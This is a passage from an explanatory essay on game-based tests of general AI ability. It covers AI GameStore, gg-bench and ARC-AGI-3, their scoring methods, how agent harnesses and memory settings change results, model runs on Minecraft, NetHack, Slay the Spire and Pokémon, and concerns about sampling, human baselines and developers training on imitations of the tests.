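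This argument is partly right, because no developer can prepare a system separately for each game in an endless collection, which makes the shortcut that worried Chollet harder to take. The claim about coverage is weaker. People also keep playing games because they are pretty or hard to put down, and hardly any game resembles nursing a sick relative for a year. Even if the whole collection did cover everything, a real test can only use a sample of it, so the choice of games matters a lot.

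### A hundred games from the app charts

Ying and colleagues built AI GameStore as a first sample. They began with 7,500 chart entries from Apple's App Store (the top 100 games in each of five categories in 15 countries) and 500 independent games from Steam. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5, then used a language model to select those that would convert well, which left 100 games. A suitable game had to be playable within a few minutes, produce a numerical score, run in a web browser and need little specialist knowledge, which ruled out poker.

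Copyright prevents researchers from putting the original games in a public benchmark, so they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a new version of each game from a description. The model tested its own code and fixed the errors. One of the researchers then played the game and asked for changes, usually four or five times. The process took about half an hour per game. People who compared video clips rated the new versions' mechanics 86 out of 100 for similarity to the originals, compared with 17 for unrelated games.

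Three annotators then rated how much each game demands of seven abilities, on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Ability | Example of a demanding game | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | Finding hidden objects in a cluttered scene | 2.23 |
| Coordination in space and time | A fast shooter | 2.04 |
| Physical reasoning | Knocking down complex structures in Angry Birds | 0.96 |
| Planning | Chess at a high level | 0.95 |
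| Learning how the game works | Discovering crafting recipes without a manual | 0.52 |
| Social reasoning | Working out what another character falsely believes | 0.50 |
| Memory | Tracking resources and enemies in a strategy game | 0.20 |

For the human baseline, 106 people recruited online played ten of the games for two minutes each, so about 11 people played each game. Seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, played every game three times. Each run also lasted two minutes of game time, but the game paused after every second. During each pause, the model received a description of the game, recent screenshots and its own notes, and chose which keys to press in each fifth of the next second.

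Ying and colleagues converted each result to

score = 100 × (model's points / median human's points)

and then raised anything below 1 to 1 and lowered anything above 10,000 to 10,000. If the median person gets 400 points and a model gets 60, the model scores 15. To combine the games, they used the geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. A model with scores of 100, 15 and 1 on three games gets the cube root of 1,500, or about 11, although the ordinary average is 39. The geometric mean stops a few spectacular wins from hiding many failures.

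The best model reached 8.5% of the human median, and the differences among the top six models were not statistically significant. On 30–40% of the games, the models scored less than 1% of the human median. They scored 10–30% on most of the others and beat the median person at a few easy games where a simple strategy was enough. Scores were lowest on games that require memory, planning or learning how the game works, and they fell further when a game required several abilities at once.

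The 8.5% figure depends partly on counting every complete failure as 1. For example, a model that fails on 35 of the 100 games has to average about 27 on the other 65 to score 8.5 overall. If the researchers had counted each failure as 0.1, the same model would have scored about 4. The models were clearly far below people, but it would be too literal to read the score as "a twelfth as good as a human".

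The finding about memory is based on few games. An average rating of 0.20 across 100 games means the ratings add up to about 20, so at most 20 games need any memory and at most six can reach level 3. The models may well be bad at remembering things, but this sample is too small to establish that firmly.

These models also date from late 2025. Later models have improved so quickly on other game tests that 8.5% is probably a poor guide to how well current models would do.

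### Games that a language model invents

Language models are trained on text about most popular games, so a model might play a copy of one by recalling advice about the original. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by having OpenAI's o1 invent the games. The model wrote rulebooks for 1,000 two-player, turn-based games, then a program for each. Researchers can generate new games for the benchmark, called gg-bench, whenever the old ones leak into training data.

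Each opponent is a small network that learned its game through a million steps of self-play and searches ahead before each move. To make sure a good player could win, Verma and colleagues compared versions of the network from different stages of training. They kept a game only if one version beat another more than 80% of the time, and used the loser as the opponent. 126 games passed this test and several checks for faulty code. The stronger versions won 91% of their games against the chosen opponents, so a score of about 90% is possible.

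The language model being tested reads the rules, the current position and a list of legal moves, and plays each game 30 times. GPT-4o won 9% of its games and Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly 10%. Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better, with o3-mini winning 31%, DeepSeek-R1 33% and o1 36%. All of these models were released in early 2025 or earlier.

These games may not be very new. In one, players secretly pick cards and the higher card wins the round. In another, elements beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors. The filtering also favored simple games, because complicated ones more often had bugs. Games about choosing and manipulating numbers made up 20% of the original thousand and 37% of the final set, while combat games fell from 31% to 9%. A model that is good at arithmetic therefore has an advantage. gg-bench also can't test whether models could work out the rules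 of a game, because it gives them the rules.

### Games without instructions

The main challenge in ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is working out the rules. Chollet co-founded the organization, and the benchmark applies his idea that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring new skills. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small puzzle games, each shown on a 64-by-64 grid of colored squares. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square, and nothing on the screen moves until the player acts. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover what the keys do and what the goal is.

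The designers left out letters, numbers and recognizable pictures so that knowledge of the world would be of little use. They also tried to make the games differ. They treated two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. In an early preview, ARC Prize found that players could beat some games with random moves. For the final version, the designers set a limit of one random success in 10,000 attempts at a level, except for the easy opening levels.

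The score counts how many actions a player needs, including those spent exploring. For each completed level it is

(human's actions / agent's actions)²

with a cap slightly above 1. The human figure is roughly the median among the people who finished the level. If that person needed 10 actions and the agent needed 20, the agent gets 25%. If it needed 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game of five levels the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. An agent that finishes only the first three levels, with twice as many actions as the human each time, scores

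0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 10%

A system can therefore make a fair amount of progress and still score low. The Decoder pointed out at the launch that machines and humans weren't on the same scale. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. An ordinary person wouldn't necessarily score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

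The choice of human baseline also matters. ARC-AGI-3 originally used the second-best human player, but in at least one level an unlucky early choice could put the best possible result out of reach. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that such a strict baseline could make a level a matter of luck, and the organization replaced it.

At first, models failed almost completely. In the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the models often understood what a single action did but not the general rule behind it, or mistook the game for one they knew from training. Six months after the launch, the best models had practically solved the benchmark. The next table combines ARC Prize's launch results with later ones from its list.

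| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

The top models have saturated ARC-AGI-3, but the test still separates them from weaker ones. Grok 4.7 scored 10% in September, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 6% in October.

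### What a model can carry from one move to the next

In July, OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved old problems in mathematics but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. They found that the official harness was partly responsible. It deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

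OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning between moves and summarized the record when it grew too long. On the public games, its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. A person who forgot their own thoughts after every move would also do badly at these games, so the original score understated what the model could do.

The effect is even larger for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares a standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes, with one that preserves its reasoning and summarizes long records. "Effort" is the setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

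| Effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the second harness, the amount of reasoning the model did made little difference. Astra could evidently work out the games, so its difficulty with the standard harness must have been mostly in remembering what it had learned.

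The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that OpenAI had declared the era of artificial general intelligence based on the 99.9% result. The headline overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two advantages in OpenAI's July experiment but reached only 38.3%, on public games that are meant to be easier than the private ones Astra played. The harness allowed Astra to use its ability, but most of that ability can't have come from the harness.

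Other harnesses supply much more. Before the launch, the ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried those harnesses on the rest. A harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The strategies built into the harnesses suited some games and were useless in others. The foundation therefore excluded harnesses from its official scores at first, and argued that a future general system shouldn't need them. It now publishes results with both the standard harness and the model provider's own.

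That seems a reasonable compromise. Preserving a model's memory adds no knowledge of the games, and people keep their memories without any help. But deciding what is worth writing down is also a useful ability, and the standard harness tests it. It is harder to decide how to treat a harness that lets the model write and run code. Astra used one to write its own maze solver for a game with guards and patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its software.

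The developers of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit, reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with their harness, compared with its official score of 30.16%. The two scores may not be comparable, because the official one comes from private games, while outside developers can normally run only the 25 public games, which are easier.

Even Astra's best results were efficient only in the number of actions it took. It used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 per attempted game plus $5 for each one they completed. In Chollet's terms, Astra needed very little experience of the new games, but his formula doesn't account for computation.

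### Familiar games fall quickly

Models have also improved rapidly at long commercial games. In the single-player game Slay the Spire, the player collects cards and fights up a tower, and one bad decision can ruin a run an hour later. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tests models on the game in a benchmark called SpireClimb. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Simon Chen, 2026) reports that the best models win over 90% of runs at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Six months earlier, they had struggled to win at all (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

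A specialist engine still does far better than general models at the highest difficulty. *Amber Eye*, by the developer 8e9f, describes one that won 90 of 100 runs at that level with one of the game's characters. It learned by self-play methods like AlphaZero's, over about 13.8 million games, and can do nothing else. This is the usual trade-off between practice and breadth, but on the easy setting the general models are no longer far behind.

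The Minecraft result is more surprising. The game has no fixed course, but players usually treat killing the Ender Dragon as its ending. To reach the dragon, they have to make tools, collect rare materials in a second world full of fire and monsters, find an underground fortress, and travel to a third world. In 2022, researchers called killing the dragon a "moonshot" for AI. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, gave four copies of Google's model that single goal, without advice about the game or assigned roles. The agents killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

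The agents played by writing short programs, 2,783 in all, and reading the text that came back. They divided up the work within the first 15 minutes and kept shared notes on dangers, supplies and faults in their tools. To find the fortress, one agent threw two magical eyes that fly toward it, measured their directions and calculated where the lines crossed. That point was 43 meters from the right room. Another agent drowned while carrying all 12 eyes the team needed. It and a teammate both sent the location to a third agent, which recovered the eyes two and a half minutes before they would have vanished. By contrast, the copies of OpenAI's models that played Brood War together hardly shared their plans.

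Here the harness was Mineflayer, a standard library for writing Minecraft bots, which supplied information and routine skills. It lists nearby blocks and creatures, including ore behind solid rock, which a human player can't see, and it gave the agents access to the dragon's internal state. It also plans walking routes. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse remains much harder. They also set the game to Easy and report only one run, so nobody knows how often the agents would succeed.

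The agents died 605 times, and the dragon killed them in 69 of those cases. The final fight took nearly 14 hours, largely because the agents didn't discover until hour 21 of the run that crystals on top of the pillars kept healing the dragon. Any guide to the fight explains this, and several were surely in the model's training data. Like the models that played StarCraft, it didn't use this information at the right moment. Over 27 hours, the four agents played a total of about 109 hours, compared with a median of 45 hours for people who finish the game, though people choose their own difficulty and play from the screen.

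Faldor and colleagues note that Gemini knows a great deal about Minecraft, so the run tested whether agents could turn that knowledge into working programs and teamwork for more than a day, not whether they could play an unfamiliar game.

Building harnesses also takes less human work than it used to. In January 2026, a blogger called Kenny was trying to design the perfect harness for NetHack, an old and difficult dungeon game, but the models struggled. In September, GPT-6 Astra won the game on its third attempt with a harness it had written itself. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that Kenny neither wrote nor read the harness code. Astra had the advantage of being able to consult the game's source code, but nobody had told it how to organize its notes or which tedious steps to automate.

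The Pokémon runs help separate the effect of the harness from the effect of familiarity with the game. GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed with a harness that gave it only images of the screen, and Claude Fable 5 finished it with a harness that took screenshots. Neither needed a list of nearby objects like the one Mineflayer provides. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3's much shorter games, and even with its reasoning preserved it scored below OpenAI's estimate for an average person. Losing its earlier reasoning explains part of the difference. The rest is probably due to familiarity, since the internet is full of advice about Pokémon but has none about ARC Prize's newly invented puzzles.

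GPT-5.6 Sol also beat a randomized daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended, so knowledge of one particular game can't explain all of its results. But the sequel resembles the original, so the model had to generalize only a little, about as much as in moving from one Honor of Kings hero to another.

### How good is the sample?

AI GameStore's first 100 games are an uneven sample of the Multiverse of Human Games. They test visual perception and timing far more than memory or social reasoning. The filter removed any game that takes longer than a few minutes or requires much knowledge, which would have excluded Slay the Spire, Minecraft and StarCraft. A system could therefore do well on the suite without being able to follow a plan for an hour. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the platform a modest beginning and showing it in a diagram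 as a small corner of the full collection. They plan to add longer games with more planning and more interaction between players.

More games of that kind would help, but someone still has to decide which games belong in the collection, so its breadth will always be partly a matter of judgment. Raji and colleagues' objection to "general" benchmarks therefore applies here too. Choosing games from App Store charts is less arbitrary than relying on a researcher's taste, but the charts still reflect what people like to play on a phone.

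Another worry is that developers will train on the test. Ying and colleagues publish only 10 of their games and keep 90 private, and their method can produce new ones from each year's charts. Players can also propose variants, so memorizing particular games won't help much. In one example, two undergraduates changed the rules of 30 games, and a language model could then program the new versions.

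But a company could run the same process itself and train a model on thousands of similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened to its two earlier benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. It noticed Google's Gemini 3 using the benchmark's color code in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned the code. The foundation therefore made ARC-AGI-3's private games different from the public ones. AI GameStore's public and private games, by contrast, are much alike. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone trained on imitations of ARC-AGI-3 before scores jumped in September. The NetHack win in the same month suggests Astra's improvement wasn't confined to colored grids.

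How much this kind of training matters depends on how broad the sample of games is. If practice on a thousand games makes a model good at every further game people can think of, it has produced the ability that the test was meant to find. If it only makes the model good at short games with a few keys and an on-screen score, the test has measured a much narrower ability. A suite of casual games can't distinguish these outcomes, so testers would have to add kinds of games that the developers didn't expect.

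Pausing the game both helps and hurts the models. They get as long as they need to think about each second of play, and many took at least 20 minutes to play a two-minute game. But they also have to commit to a full second of key presses at a time, while a person can react to a surprise in about a quarter of a second. Ying and colleagues reply that models did about as badly on puzzles and other games where timing hardly matters, so slow reactions can't be the main cause of the low scores. This is a convincing defense of the low scores, but it wouldn't help to interpret a high one, because a model that matches people only when the game is paused for it lacks an ability they have. Ying and colleagues agree that a truly general system should play in real time.

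ARC-AGI-3's omission of real-time play matters. According to Swerdlow, GPT-6 Astra was still no better than a beginner at Brood War in the same month that it nearly completed ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize says that solving its benchmark isn't proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more open-ended.

Finally, the human baseline in AI GameStore comes from about 11 people playing each game for two minutes, and none of them returned to a game later. Two minutes is enough to show how well someone handles a game at first, but too short to measure how well they learn, which the proposal was supposed to compare. Many of the players may also have known the original games, or others like them. Ying and colleagues point out that models and people had the same two minutes and that players could retry within them, which makes the comparison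 more even but doesn't make it a better test of learning.

Epoch AI's EBR-bench comes closer, although it uses only one game. Models play the board game Earthborne Rangers ten times, and the benchmark measures how much they improve. Epoch AI prefers somewhat obscure games, so that models start out weak but have room to improve, and regards learning such a game as a reasonable stand-in for learning a new job. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over the ten games. Giving people and models ten attempts at each game in AI GameStore would measure improvement across a broader sample of games, at perhaps ten times the cost.
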